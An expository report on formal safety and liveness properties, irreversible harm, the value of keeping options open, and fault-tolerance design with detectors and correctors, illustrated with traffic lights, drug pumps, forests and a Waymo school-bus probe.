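# Safety as a property that cannot be regained once lost, and what this means for designing autonomous systems

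## What it means, formally, for a safety property to be lost for good

In computer science, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens while a system runs, such as two trains occupying the same stretch of track or an account balance dropping below zero. A liveness property is a requirement that some good thing eventually happens, such as a train arriving or a payment going through. Computer scientists use both to specify programs, network protocols and machine controllers. Once a system has broken a safety property, nothing it does afterwards can change that, whereas a system that has not yet satisfied a liveness property may still do so. This difference affects how much effort designers of autonomous systems should put into preventing failures and how much into recovering from them.

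The distinction between safety and liveness came out of work on programs in which several processes run at once. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defined a safety property as one which states that "something will not happen" and a liveness property as one which states that "something must happen". The words "bad" and "good", now standard, do not appear in these definitions, and the theory does not depend on them. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) traced the idea to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on single-process programs. Floyd had proved that a program gives a right answer if it stops (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). Few multiprocess programs are supposed to stop, so Lamport generalized partial correctness to safety, which is what the program is allowed to do, and termination to liveness,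 which is what it must eventually do.

### Executions and properties

Suppose a controller runs the traffic lights at a junction where a north–south road crosses an east–west road, with one light for each road. A *state* of the junction records the colour of both lights and which cars are waiting. An *execution* is the infinite sequence of states the junction passes through. If a system halts, its last state repeats for ever. A *partial execution* is a finite beginning of such a sequence, such as all the junction's states up to noon today.

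A *property* is a set of executions, namely those that meet some requirement. A system has the property when every execution it can produce belongs to the set. Two properties matter at the junction:

- Exclusion: the two lights are never both green.
- Service: every car that waits eventually gets a green light.

A junction stuck on red in both directions satisfies Exclusion but not Service, while the reverse is true of one stuck on green in both directions.

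### The bad thing has to be irremediable

Lamport made safety rigorous in 1984. A year later Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions of both terms that most of the field still uses. In what follows σ and β stand for infinite sequences of states, α for a finite one, σᵢ for the first i states of σ, and αβ for α followed by β. Then P is a safety property if and only if

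∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0 ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

If an execution violates P, then it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates P. For example, if both lights at the junction show green in the fortieth state, we can take i = 40. Every continuation from there still contains a state with two green lights, so it violates Exclusion.

Alpern and Schneider call such a beginning irremediable because the property requires that the bad thing *never* happens. If a later event could make up for the bad thing, an execution containing both would satisfy the property, and the requirement would not have been "never". If a controller notices two green lights and turns one of them red within a second, the engineer in charge may find that acceptable. But then the engineer's requirement is a different set of executions, "two greens never last longer than a second", and once two greens have lasted longer than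 that, no later event can undo the violation. Tolerating brief faults changes what counts as the bad thing but does not make it remediable.

Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, gives a very simple example. The property "always x > 0" is violated the first time x drops to zero or below, and it stays violated even if x is positive from then on. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, require the "bad thing" that violates a safety property to be both observable in finite time and irremediable. Their example is a policy that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. A forbidden write appears in a finite record of the program's execution, and no later event can undo it.

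Under this definition, a system can violate a safety property without causing any damage. Two lights that are green at once violate Exclusion whether they cause a pile-up or no car is in sight. This report uses "irreversible" for a separate idea, that a change in the physical world cannot be undone.

### Why a liveness property always leaves hope

P is a liveness property if and only if

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

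If P is a liveness property, every partial execution can be continued so that the whole execution satisfies P. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero in a footnote on this point: "While there's life there's hope." Service, the property that every waiting car eventually gets its turn, is an example. Even if a driver has been sitting at a red light for three hours, the whole execution satisfies Service if the light turns green in the next state and every later car gets through.

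Their argument for this definition is by contradiction. Suppose a liveness property had a partial execution with no continuation that satisfied the property. That partial execution would be a bad thing that the property rules out, so the property would be, at least in part, a safety property. No definition of liveness can therefore be looser than theirs, but it could be tighter, and they considered some that were. Under "absolute liveness", any execution that satisfies the property must still satisfy it when placed after any beginning. Service fails this test. An execution in which no car ever comes and both lights stay red satisfies Service, but if it follows a beginning in which one car has arrived, that car waits forever. Since guaranteed service is about as clear a case of liveness as there is, they kept the looser definition. They also conceded that nobody can prove such a definition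 right, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined notions. For safety, Roşu compared the definitions in circulation, some over finite records, some over infinite ones and some over both, and established one-to-one correspondences between them, which offers some reassurance.

A good thing, unlike a bad one, need not happen at a particular moment. For example, "the lights keep changing forever" is a liveness property, but there is no state at which it has been fulfilled.

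Under this definition, a property can count as not yet lost even when the system can no longer satisfy it, because β ranges over all sequences of states, including those that this junction could never produce. If the green lamp on the north–south road has burnt out and nobody will ever replace it, the junction can no longer satisfy Service. The partial execution so far is still not irremediable, because the definition allows a continuation in which the lamp lights up.

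Safety and liveness therefore require different proofs. To prove safety, we find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break. If the controller changes one light at a time, and turns a light green only while the other is red, then no step can make both lights green, so Exclusion holds forever if it holds at the start. To prove liveness, we find a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of light changes left before a waiting car can go. We must also assume that the controller keeps running. Lamport noted in 1977 that proving liveness requires excluding executions in which the same process always takes the next step, whereas these executions make no difference to safety.

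### Every requirement splits into a safety part and a liveness part

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their proof, safety properties are the closed sets of a natural topology on executions, and liveness properties are the dense sets. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) recasts the proof in terms of a closure operation, without topology.

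Let P be any property, and let C, the closure of P, be the set of executions whose every finite beginning can be continued to an execution in P. At no point during an execution in C does P become impossible to satisfy.

C is a safety property. If an execution σ is not in C, then some beginning σᵢ of it has no continuation in P, so every other execution that begins with σᵢ is also outside C.

Let L = P ∪ ¬C, the set of executions that either satisfy P or reach a point after which P can no longer be satisfied. L is a liveness property because every partial execution α can be extended to an execution in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, every continuation of α lies outside C and is therefore in L.

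Finally, since P is contained in C,

C ∩ L = (C ∩ P) ∪ (C ∩ ¬C) = P

which is the theorem.

The decomposition can be applied to a start-up rule for the junction, which requires both lights to stay red until the controller finishes its self-test and requires the self-test to finish. The closure C contains the executions in which both lights stay red until the test finishes, together with those in which the test never finishes and the lights stay red forever. This is the safety part, "no light leaves red before the test is over". The liveness part can be the set L from the proof or, more naturally, "the test eventually finishes", which gives the same intersection. If a log records a light changing too early, the start-up rule is lost, but if it records only a self-test that has been running for days with both lights red, the rule can still be satisfied.

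A less well-known result in the same paper is that, for any system with at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties. Liveness properties can conflict. For example, "from some point on, the north–south light is always green" and "from some point on, the north–south light is always red" are both liveness properties. No partial execution rules out either one, but satisfying both is impossible from the first state. A designer who checks each requirement separately and finds that recovery is always possible has therefore not shown that recovery is possible for all the requirements together.

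### Deadlines, speed limits and averages

"Respond eventually" is a liveness property, but *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), from the software newsletter Computer Things, lists "respond within 100 milliseconds" as a safety property. A finite record can violate the second requirement beyond repair, because once 100 milliseconds have passed without a response, a later one does not help. In the same way, Service becomes a safety property if it requires a green light within ninety seconds.

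Strictly, bounded response is not a safety property unless time is assumed to progress, because a sequence of states could exist in which the clock creeps towards the deadline and never reaches it. No response ever comes in that sequence, yet every finite beginning of it leaves time for one. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Among executions in which the clock advances without bound, a missed deadline always shows in some finite beginning, so bounded response behaves as a safety property.

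A system that does nothing can still violate a safety property that sets a deadline. A junction stuck on red satisfies Exclusion indefinitely, but it breaks the ninety-second rule as soon as one car has waited too long. Deadlines are therefore an exception to the popular claim, repeated in Computer Things, that a system satisfies all its safety properties by doing nothing.

"The vehicle never exceeds the speed limit" is a safety property. "The vehicle may exceed the limit but always comes back below it" is a liveness property, because the vehicle can still brake no matter how it has driven so far. Both use the same condition, speed at or below the limit, but only the second counts a later return to that condition as success. Such a property is *recoverable*, meaning that the condition may fail for a time and later hold again. However, a vehicle that has driven at twice the limit for ten years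 has not yet violated this requirement. Adding a fixed maximum time above the limit turns the requirement into a safety property.

Manna's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* sorts requirements about behavior over time into classes, including recurrence (a condition always comes back) and persistence (a condition eventually holds and stays that way). The documentation of Spot, a software toolkit for working with such requirements, classifies a standard collection of 55 specification patterns this way, with 37 in the safety class and 12 in recurrence. If that collection is representative, most requirements that engineers write are safety properties, which no later behavior can repair after a single violation.

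Averages are the most likely to mislead, because people use them to state targets for safety in the everyday sense. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends safety and liveness from yes-or-no requirements to measured quantities. It uses an imaginary device, a "ghost monitor", that watches an execution one observation at a time and tracks which final values are still possible. If the hypothesis is that the maximum response time is at most five clock ticks, the monitor can reject it as soon as a wait reaches six ticks. But it can never reject a hypothesis about the long-run *average* response time, because every value from zero to infinity is still possible after any finite record.

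The same holds for a target such as "the long-run failure rate is below 1%". Suppose a delivery robot has failed on 500 of its first 1,000 trips. After 49,001 more trips without a failure, its failure rate so far would be below 1%, and if no later trip ever failed, the long-run rate would be zero. A million clean trips would not establish the target either, since every trip after them might fail. No finite record refutes the requirement, so by the definition above it is a liveness property, even if the people who wrote it call it a safety requirement.

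A record of 500 failures in 1,000 trips is overwhelming evidence against a 1% failure rate if later trips resemble the earlier ones. That is an assumption about the process that produces the trips, and the conclusion still carries some probability of error. The record by itself does not rule out meeting the long-run target. A designer who wants a failure target that a record can refute has to set it over a window, such as fewer than 100 failures in any 10,000 consecutive trips. The hundredth failure inside a window is then irremediable. This target is stricter than the original, because a robot that fails independently with probability 0.9% on each trip meets the long-run target but will almost surely break the windowed one if it runs forever.

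### Secrecy is not a property of one execution

All of this assumes that one can judge each execution by itself. That is impossible for some requirements, and secrecy is the main example. Suppose the police can ask the junction controller for a clear run of green lights, and nobody watching the lights should be able to tell whether they have asked. One cannot tell from a single day's log whether the controller meets this requirement, because that depends on whether another execution, without a police request, could have produced the same pattern of lights.

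Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this sort *hyperproperties*. A property is a set of executions, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of executions, in effect a list of the acceptable systems. Requiring the mean response time in each execution to be under one second is an ordinary property, but requiring the mean over all executions to be under one second is a hyperproperty, because a slow execution is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

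If a system has an ordinary property, any system that does only some of the same things has it too, because removing executions cannot introduce a bad one. Engineers rely on this rule, but it can fail for hyperproperties such as secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the program is restricted so that it always outputs the secret bit, it reveals the secret, even though every execution of the restricted program was already an execution of the original.

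Some secrecy requirements can still be violated irremediably, but the evidence of a violation is a finite *set* of finite records. One such requirement is that whenever two executions start out looking the same to the public, they go on looking the same. Two logs that start alike and then diverge show that a system violates it, and no further log can change that. Other secrecy requirements cannot be refuted this way. Generalised noninterference, for instance, requires that for any two executions of a system there be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. An inspector who has collected a thousand logs without finding the third can never rule out that it will appear later.

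## A broken rule, an irreversible harm and a lost safety margin

Two green lights at an empty junction violate Exclusion for good, yet they hurt nobody. People who say that safety, once lost, cannot be regained often have more in mind than a failed specification. They may be talking about any of these losses:

- A broken rule: the system has violated a specification, and nothing it does later changes that.
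- An irreversible harm: the world has changed in a way that no available action can undo.
- A lost safety margin: the system has entered a hazardous state, in which harm has become possible or likely but has not yet occurred. Often the system can still leave that state.

A car that runs a red light and kills a cyclist breaks a rule, loses its safety margin and causes irreversible harm within two seconds, which makes the three easy to confuse. They can also occur separately, and each requires something different from a designer.

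### Hazards and accidents

Safety engineers distinguish between a hazard and an accident. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, uses the word "loss" for an accident or any other outcome that is unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. Losses include death, injury, pollution, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas and the wind carries it away from the town, a hazard has occurred but nobody has suffered a loss.

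The distinction depends on what designers can control. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Similarly, two green lights at once are a hazard even when no car is in sight, since the junction's designers cannot control when cars arrive. A hazard must also be a state that the system can avoid while still doing its job. An aircraft in flight might crash, but Leveson and Thomas do not count flight as a hazard, because then nobody could build aircraft.

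An analyst turns a hazard into a requirement by inverting it. The hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes the constraint that aircraft must keep a minimum separation. Leveson and Thomas then add a constraint that if aircraft violate this separation, the system must detect the violation and prevent a collision. If two aircraft come too close and turn away in time, they cannot undo their violation of the separation rule, but they have avoided a collision and regained their safety margin. Some hazardous states do not allow this recovery. Two aircraft one second apart on crossing paths may have no manoeuvre left that avoids a collision, even though neither is damaged yet.

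### Five cases

| Case | Broken rule? | Irreversible harm? | Hazardous state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lights are green at an empty junction | Yes | No | Yes, until one light turns red |
| Two aircraft come too close and miss | Yes | No | Yes, until they separate |
| A vehicle kills a pedestrian | Yes, if a rule forbids it | Yes | Yes, just before the impact |
| A hospital system publishes a diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes, while more people can still read it |
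| A patient deteriorates while a system waits for approval | No, unless a rule sets a deadline | Yes | Yes, until treatment starts or the damage is complete |

The harm from publishing a secret depends on the secret. Nobody can make readers forget a published diagnosis. Nobody can withdraw a published password either, but its owner can change it, and if no one has used it in the meantime, the leak causes no further harm. In both cases the system has broken a rule such as "never send this file outside the hospital". An inspector can check such a rule on a single execution, but cannot check secrecy in general that way.

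The patient is the hardest case for the view that safety means following safety rules. Suppose a system may give an antibiotic only after a doctor approves it, the doctor does not answer, and the infection does permanent damage overnight. The system has followed its rule. A deadline for treatment would have made the delay a violation, but someone would have had to foresee the need for one.

Road traffic offers a current example of rules broken without known injury. In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced a query into 2,895 vehicles run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator was reviewing a defect that could make the vehicles slow down or stop for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then pass them. Waymo said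 it had updated the software on all affected vehicles by November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that. The company's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...* (2026).

Each time a vehicle passed a stopped bus, it broke a traffic rule, and no software update can undo that. It also entered a hazardous state, because a child might have been crossing, but it left that state a few seconds later. The regulator is asking whether the update made the vehicles less likely to repeat the violation on later trips.

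### Does it follow that designers must prevent rather than repair?

A common argument for putting prevention first has three steps:

1. Once an execution has violated a safety property, no continuation of it satisfies the property.
2. So later good conduct cannot make up for the violation.
3. So designers must prevent violations, not plan to repair them.

Step 1 is true by definition, which limits what it can establish. Alpern and Schneider put no restriction on the bad thing except that it must happen at an identifiable point. One of their examples is first-come-first-served, which a print queue violates when it prints a later job before an earlier one. By step 1, that violation is as final as a fatal crash. Whether a violation has occurred depends on the specification. An aviation authority could require that aircraft never come within five nautical miles of each other, or only that they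 never collide, and a flight could break the first rule without breaking the second.

Engineers have good reason to forbid hazards as strictly as harms, because a rule against a hazard is broken before the damage occurs, which leaves time to act. A looser rule that allows for recovery from the hazard may also be reasonable. But the rule "the vehicle kills no one" can't sensibly be loosened in this way, because no later event can reverse a death.

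In step 2, "make up for" can mean either making the execution satisfy the property or compensating the people harmed. Step 1 supports only the claim that later conduct cannot make the execution satisfy the property, so compensation may still be possible. If a delivery robot knocks over a fence, its operator can pay for a new one, and the owner may end up no worse off. Hardly anyone would then mind that the execution still contains a broken fence.

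Courts have to decide when compensation is enough. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) explains that American courts refuse a preliminary injunction, an order that stops some conduct before the trial, unless the plaintiff shows that "irreparable harm" is likely without it. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017) describes several ways a loss can be irreparable. There may be no way to restore the earlier state of affairs, or the available remedy may not be enough, or outsiders may never be able to know whether it is enough.

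Sunstein argues that people do not value a species, a friendship or a child on the same scale as money, so even a generous payment does not replace what they have lost. This does not make such goods infinitely valuable, and people do put prices on the risk of losing them. Step 2 therefore holds for a death in a sense that matters to the people involved, but for a fence only in a formal sense.

Even where nothing can make up for a violation, step 3 needs a further assumption about costs. Suppose that a precaution costs c and cuts the probability of a violation from p to q, and that a violation does harm H. If the designer weighs costs against expected harm, the precaution is worthwhile only if

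(p − q) × H > c

For example, suppose a delivery robot crushes a garden flower on one delivery in a hundred, and the gardeners value each flower at $5. A crushed flower is gone for good, but the expected harm is five cents per delivery. A sensor that would save every flower but add ten cents to the cost of each delivery is not worth buying.

Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety* describes how engineers ordinarily rank risks by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by its severity. They aim for acceptably low risk because nobody can fully guarantee the safety of any nontrivial system. A sidewalk delivery robot, for example, may count as safe enough if its accidents are rare and much less frequent than those human operators cause.

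Step 3 also treats prevention and repair as alternatives, although most designs need both. Kästner retells Leveson's example of a tank that holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst (lower p), but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse (higher H). A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can make even a thin-walled tank safer, because it returns the system from a hazardous state to a safe one.

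A weaker version of the argument holds despite these objections. Prevention has to come first when no compensation would be adequate and the violation would either be a severe harm itself or lead to one before anyone could intervene. For other violations, the choice between prevention and repair depends on the disadvantages of each.

### Irreversibility and severity

Whether a harm is permanent does not determine how serious it is. Sunstein gives the examples of losing a wisdom tooth and losing a tiny forest with no wildlife, which are permanent losses that do not justify special precautions. A software fault that wipes out every balance at a large bank for two days does enormous damage, even though the bank can restore the balances from its backups.

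*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two separate principles. For irreversible harms whose size and likelihood are unknown, regulators should pay to keep the ability to prevent them later. For potential catastrophes, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case. The same harm can fall under both principles. Permanence usually makes a harm worse because it lasts longer, but a very small harm can still be small even if it is permanent.

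Whether a harm counts as irreversible depends on how we describe it. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible under a narrow enough description. In Sunstein's example, someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon's work forever. Likewise, the bank's customers will never get back the two days when they could not pay their bills.

Under broader descriptions, reversibility is often a matter of degree. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest that farmers have cleared. A secondary forest can grow in its place and may look the same, but its ecology will be different. A designer listing a machine's irreversible actions therefore has to specify which features of the earlier state matter, and how soon and at what cost someone must be able to restore them.

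### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Apart from the size of the harm, irreversibility matters because someone who has acted irreversibly cannot use what they learn afterwards to revise the decision.

Two papers established this result in economics in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or clear-cut it before the authorities could assess the costs and benefits. They concluded that decision-makers should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to account for the options it destroys. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

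A small example shows the effect. Suppose that developing a forest now yields 10 and developing it next year yields 8. Preserving it is worth either 0 or 18, with equal odds, and the owner will find out which by next year.

An owner who ignores the prospect of learning compares three fixed plans. Developing now looks best because it yields 10, while developing next year yields 8 and preserving the forest yields 9 on average.

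An owner who waits and then decides does better. If the forest turns out to be worth 18, the owner keeps it. If it turns out to be worth 0, the owner develops it and gets 8. The average is

½ × 18 + ½ × 8 = 13

which beats the 10 from developing now. The best fixed plan that leaves the forest standing this year is worth only 9. The difference, 13 − 9 = 4, is the *quasi-option value*, the value of being able to learn for someone who does not act yet.

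If V is the uncertain value of preservation and E stands for the average, the general formula for this example is

quasi-option value = E[max(8, V)] − max(8, E[V])

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this quantity is never negative, because the average of the larger of two numbers is at least as great as the larger of their averages. The quantity also does not depend on risk aversion, since the owner in the example cares only about averages.

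By waiting instead of developing now, the owner gains 13 − 10 = 3, not 4. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes these two quantities, which other economists had treated as equivalent. The 3 is the option value as the economists Dixit and Pindyck define it, which is the best result when the owner can wait and learn minus the best result in a now-or-never choice. The OECD chapter gives the name "quasi-option value" to a difference that would also come to 3 in this example.

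Under Traeger's decision rule, the owner should develop now only if the advantage of doing so over never developing exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to develop later without learning anything. Here the advantage is 10 − 9 = 1 and the two values sum to 4 + 0 = 4, so the owner should wait.

Preserving the forest can be justified at a much lower probability of the good outcome if the owner can learn before deciding. Let p be the probability that the forest is worth 18. Waiting to learn is worth 18p + 8(1 − p), or 8 + 10p, which exceeds the 10 from developing now when p is above 20%. Without learning, preservation beats developing now only if 18p exceeds 10, which requires p to be above about 56%. Between these two probabilities, an owner who compares averages and ignores the chance to learn will cut down the forest when it would have been better to wait.

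The case for waiting depends on irreversibility, uncertainty and a prospect of learning. If the owner could restore the forest at no cost, they would not need to wait. If the owner would learn nothing new by next year, waiting would be worth 9 and developing now 10. Delay must also not reduce the payoff from developing too much. If developing next year yielded less than 2 instead of 8, developing now would be better even with learning.

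It also matters how the information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Economists who study AI adoption disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how information arrives. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can learn about the risks over time, and find that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers regulators who learn about harms from real-world use. This generally favours faster adoption, because it reveals harms sooner, and the case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

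Evidence on the size of quasi-option values in practice is limited and mixed. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. People implicitly wanted compensation of more than 75% of their average willingness to pay for committing to an improvement at once rather than learning about it for another year.

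### Inaction can be irreversible too

Waiting keeps the forest available next year, but in many real decisions waiting destroys options too. In such cases, Sunstein writes, we are dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A country cannot recover the money it spends on cutting greenhouse gas emissions if the cuts turn out to be unnecessary, which is a reason to wait. But some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to act at once. Similarly, replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power reduces one irreversible risk and increases another.

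A rule against taking any irreversible risk therefore gives no guidance when every option carries one. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, argues that an attempt to take precautions against everything would forbid every step, "including no step at all". The patient with the infection is in this position, because taking a dose of antibiotic and going a night without one are both irreversible. Waiting for the doctor is worthwhile only if the doctor's answer is likely to improve the decision enough to outweigh the harm the infection will do in the meantime.

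Defenders of precaution reply that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* compares offshore oil drilling, which risks catastrophic and irreversible harm, with conserving the same amount of energy, which carries no appreciable risk. Sunstein similarly judges that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible expense of greater cuts in emissions. Both arguments depend on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, because either side could cite an irreversible loss.

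## Which failures a system may recover from and which it must prevent

Designers cannot prevent every fault, such as a memory chip losing a bit or a network losing a message, but they can choose which requirements the system still meets while faults occur. After a memory error, the junction controller might still satisfy both Exclusion and Service, satisfy Exclusion but not Service, or show two green lights for a moment and then recover. All three are forms of *fault tolerance*, which only means that a system behaves in a well-defined way once faults occur.

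### What a system may give up while faults occur

*Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) distinguishes four forms of fault tolerance by whether a system still meets its safety and liveness requirements when faults occur.

| Form | Safety | Liveness | The junction after a memory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Kept | Kept | A spare controller takes over and the lights keep changing |
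| Fail-safe | Kept | May be lost | Both lights turn red and stay red |
| Nonmasking | May be lost for a time | Kept | Both lights may show green briefly, then normal service returns |
| None | May be lost | May be lost | Both lights may stay green forever |

Arora and Kulkarni (1998), in *Detectors and Correctors*, define the first three forms exactly. Let SPEC be the set of executions that meet the system's full specification. The forms differ in where the system's executions must lie when faults occur:

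- Masking: in SPEC itself.
- Fail-safe: in the smallest safety specification that contains SPEC. This is the closure from the decomposition theorem, the set of executions that never reach a point where SPEC has become impossible to satisfy.
- Nonmasking: in (true)\*SPEC, the set of executions that consist of an arbitrary finite beginning followed by an ending in SPEC.

If both lights at the junction are green for forty states and the controller then follows every rule forever, the execution is in (true)\*SPEC but still violates Exclusion. A nonmasking system therefore meets only a weaker requirement than the original. This weaker requirement is a liveness property, because any partial execution can be continued with an execution from SPEC. If masking is impractical, the designer must choose between a pure safety property and a pure liveness property.

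Researchers have mostly studied the forms of fault tolerance that keep safety. Gärtner explains that safety matters more than liveness in most applications, and that a user who sees that a system has stopped can restart it. Nonmasking tolerance is useful where masking would take too many resources or is provably impossible.

One system can also respond to different faults differently. Gärtner's example is the ground control system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which masked the failure of any single component but stopped in a safe state after two successive failures. In the second case, its designers considered protecting the cargo and the launch site more important than launching the rocket.

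### A program that leaves its normal states and returns

In this theory a fault is an unwanted step that changes the system's state, and a *fault class* is a set of such steps. The *invariant* P is a set of states in which the program normally stays and from which it behaves correctly. The *fault span* T is a larger set that contains the states the program can reach when faults occur.

Gärtner illustrates these terms with a program that has one variable, x, and three actions:

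1. If x = 1, set x to 2.
2. If x = 2, set x to 1.
3. If x = 0, set x to 1.

Without faults, x alternates between 1 and 2 and the third action never runs. The fault class contains a single fault, which can set x to 0 at any time. The invariant is therefore {1, 2} and the fault span is {0, 1, 2}. The program tolerates the fault because three conditions hold:

- Every state in P is also in T.
- Neither the program's actions nor the fault can lead out of T.
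- From any state in T, the program's own actions eventually lead back to P.

In an execution with one fault, x might take the values 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The three conditions don't determine whether x = 0 is bad, and under some specifications it could be harmless. Gärtner's specification for the program requires x always to be 1 or 2, so the fault violates safety and the tolerance is nonmasking.

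Suppose x sets the rate at which a pump gives a patient a drug, with 1 for a low rate and 2 for a high one. If the pump closes its valve whenever it reads 0, the patient goes without the drug for an instant. The requirement "never exceed the high rate" still holds, and the program masks the fault in Arora and Kulkarni's sense, since every execution is acceptable. (Gärtner's formal version of masking is stricter and would not let the program leave its invariant at all.)

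But if the pump opens its valve fully when it reads 0, a fatal dose may flow before the third action runs. The program still returns to {1, 2} and satisfies all three conditions, even if the accident has already happened at x = 0.

No extra check in the program could prevent this accident, because the fault causes it directly. Jhumka and Suri, in *Designing Efficient Fail-Safe Multitolerant Systems*, exclude such faults from their theory because a program cannot tolerate them. Their example is a network in which only one process at a time may hold a token. Their theory covers a fault that duplicates the token, because a process can check whether another process holds one before it accepts the copy. It excludes a fault that forces the copy on a second process, because that leaves no time for a check. Preventing the pump accident would require different hardware, such as a valve too narrow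 to pass a fatal dose.

### Detectors and correctors

Arora and Kulkarni divide the components that make a system fault-tolerant into two kinds. A *detector*, such as an error-detecting code or a watchdog program, recognises whether some condition holds. It must never report the condition when it is false, must eventually report it if it stays true, and must not withdraw the report while the condition remains true. A *corrector*, such as a reset procedure, also restores the condition when it does not hold.

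Arora and Kulkarni proved that a program which satisfies a safety specification contains detectors, components that check whether a condition holds. They assumed that the current state holds all the history that matters, so whether a step violates the specification depends only on the states just before and after it. Each action therefore has a set of states in which the program can safely take it. A program that never violates safety takes the action only in those states, so in effect it checks that it is in one of them before acting.

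They also proved that a program which eventually meets its full specification contains correctors. Such a program always returns to its invariant and stays there until the next fault, which is what a corrector does.

Both theorems cover programs built by extending a simpler program that lacks fault tolerance. The proofs show that such a program "contains" a detector or corrector only in the sense that the program as a whole behaves as one, so an engineer may not find a separate module with that job. The condition a detector checks can even be trivial if the action is safe in every state.

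A small program for reading memory shows why a corrector alone cannot deliver safety. The program copies the value stored at some address into a variable called data. A fault can remove the address from memory, and reading it then returns an arbitrary value. Arora and Kulkarni compare three repairs:

- With a detector only, the program reads the address after confirming that it is in memory. It never delivers a wrong value, but it may never deliver any value.
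- With a corrector only, one action puts the missing entry back, perhaps from a disk, while another reads the address. Nothing makes the reading wait for the repair, so the program may deliver a wrong value first and the right one later.
- With both, the program restores the entry, confirms that it is there and then reads it. This masks the fault.

If a train's brakes use the value, a wrong one may cause a crash before the right one arrives. To preserve safety, something must block the dangerous action until the repair is complete. Arora and Kulkarni prove that a program masks faults if it never violates safety during them and always returns to its invariant afterwards.

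Detection is easier than correction, according to Gärtner, but it is still hard in a system spread over several machines. No machine can observe the whole system's state at once, and if messages can take arbitrarily long, no machine can tell a crashed neighbour from a slow one. One remedy is a central observer that collects reports from all the machines and works out whether a dangerous condition *may* hold. The machines must then wait for the observer's permission before taking any step that could affect that condition. This protects safety but slows the system, and if the observer crashes, the system may stop for good.

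### How quickly a detector has to act

*Detection latency* is the number of steps a program takes after a harmful fault before a detector halts it. *On Systematic Design of Fast and Perfect Detectors* (Jhumka, Gärtner and colleagues, 2002) introduced this measure and an algorithm that reduces it to zero.

One example is a program that reads two sensors and outputs the sum, which must lie between 10 and 25. The first sensor gives 10, but a fault changes the stored value to 25. Unless stopped, the program then reads 5 from the second sensor and outputs 30, which is out of range. An earlier algorithm by Kulkarni and Arora would block only the addition, so the program would still read the second sensor after the fault. The newer algorithm halts the program before that reading. Both prevent the violation, but the newer algorithm detects the error sooner, which leaves less time for it to spread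 to other parts of the system.

Early detection can also halt a program that would have recovered by luck. In another of their examples, one process adds two numbers whose sum must not exceed 50. A fault sets the first number to 45. Another process sets the second number to 15 and may later lower it to 0. The sum is 60 if the adding process copies the second number before it drops, and 45 if it copies it afterwards. A detector that catches every dangerous step has to stop the program before the second number becomes 15, although some continuations would have kept the sum at 45.

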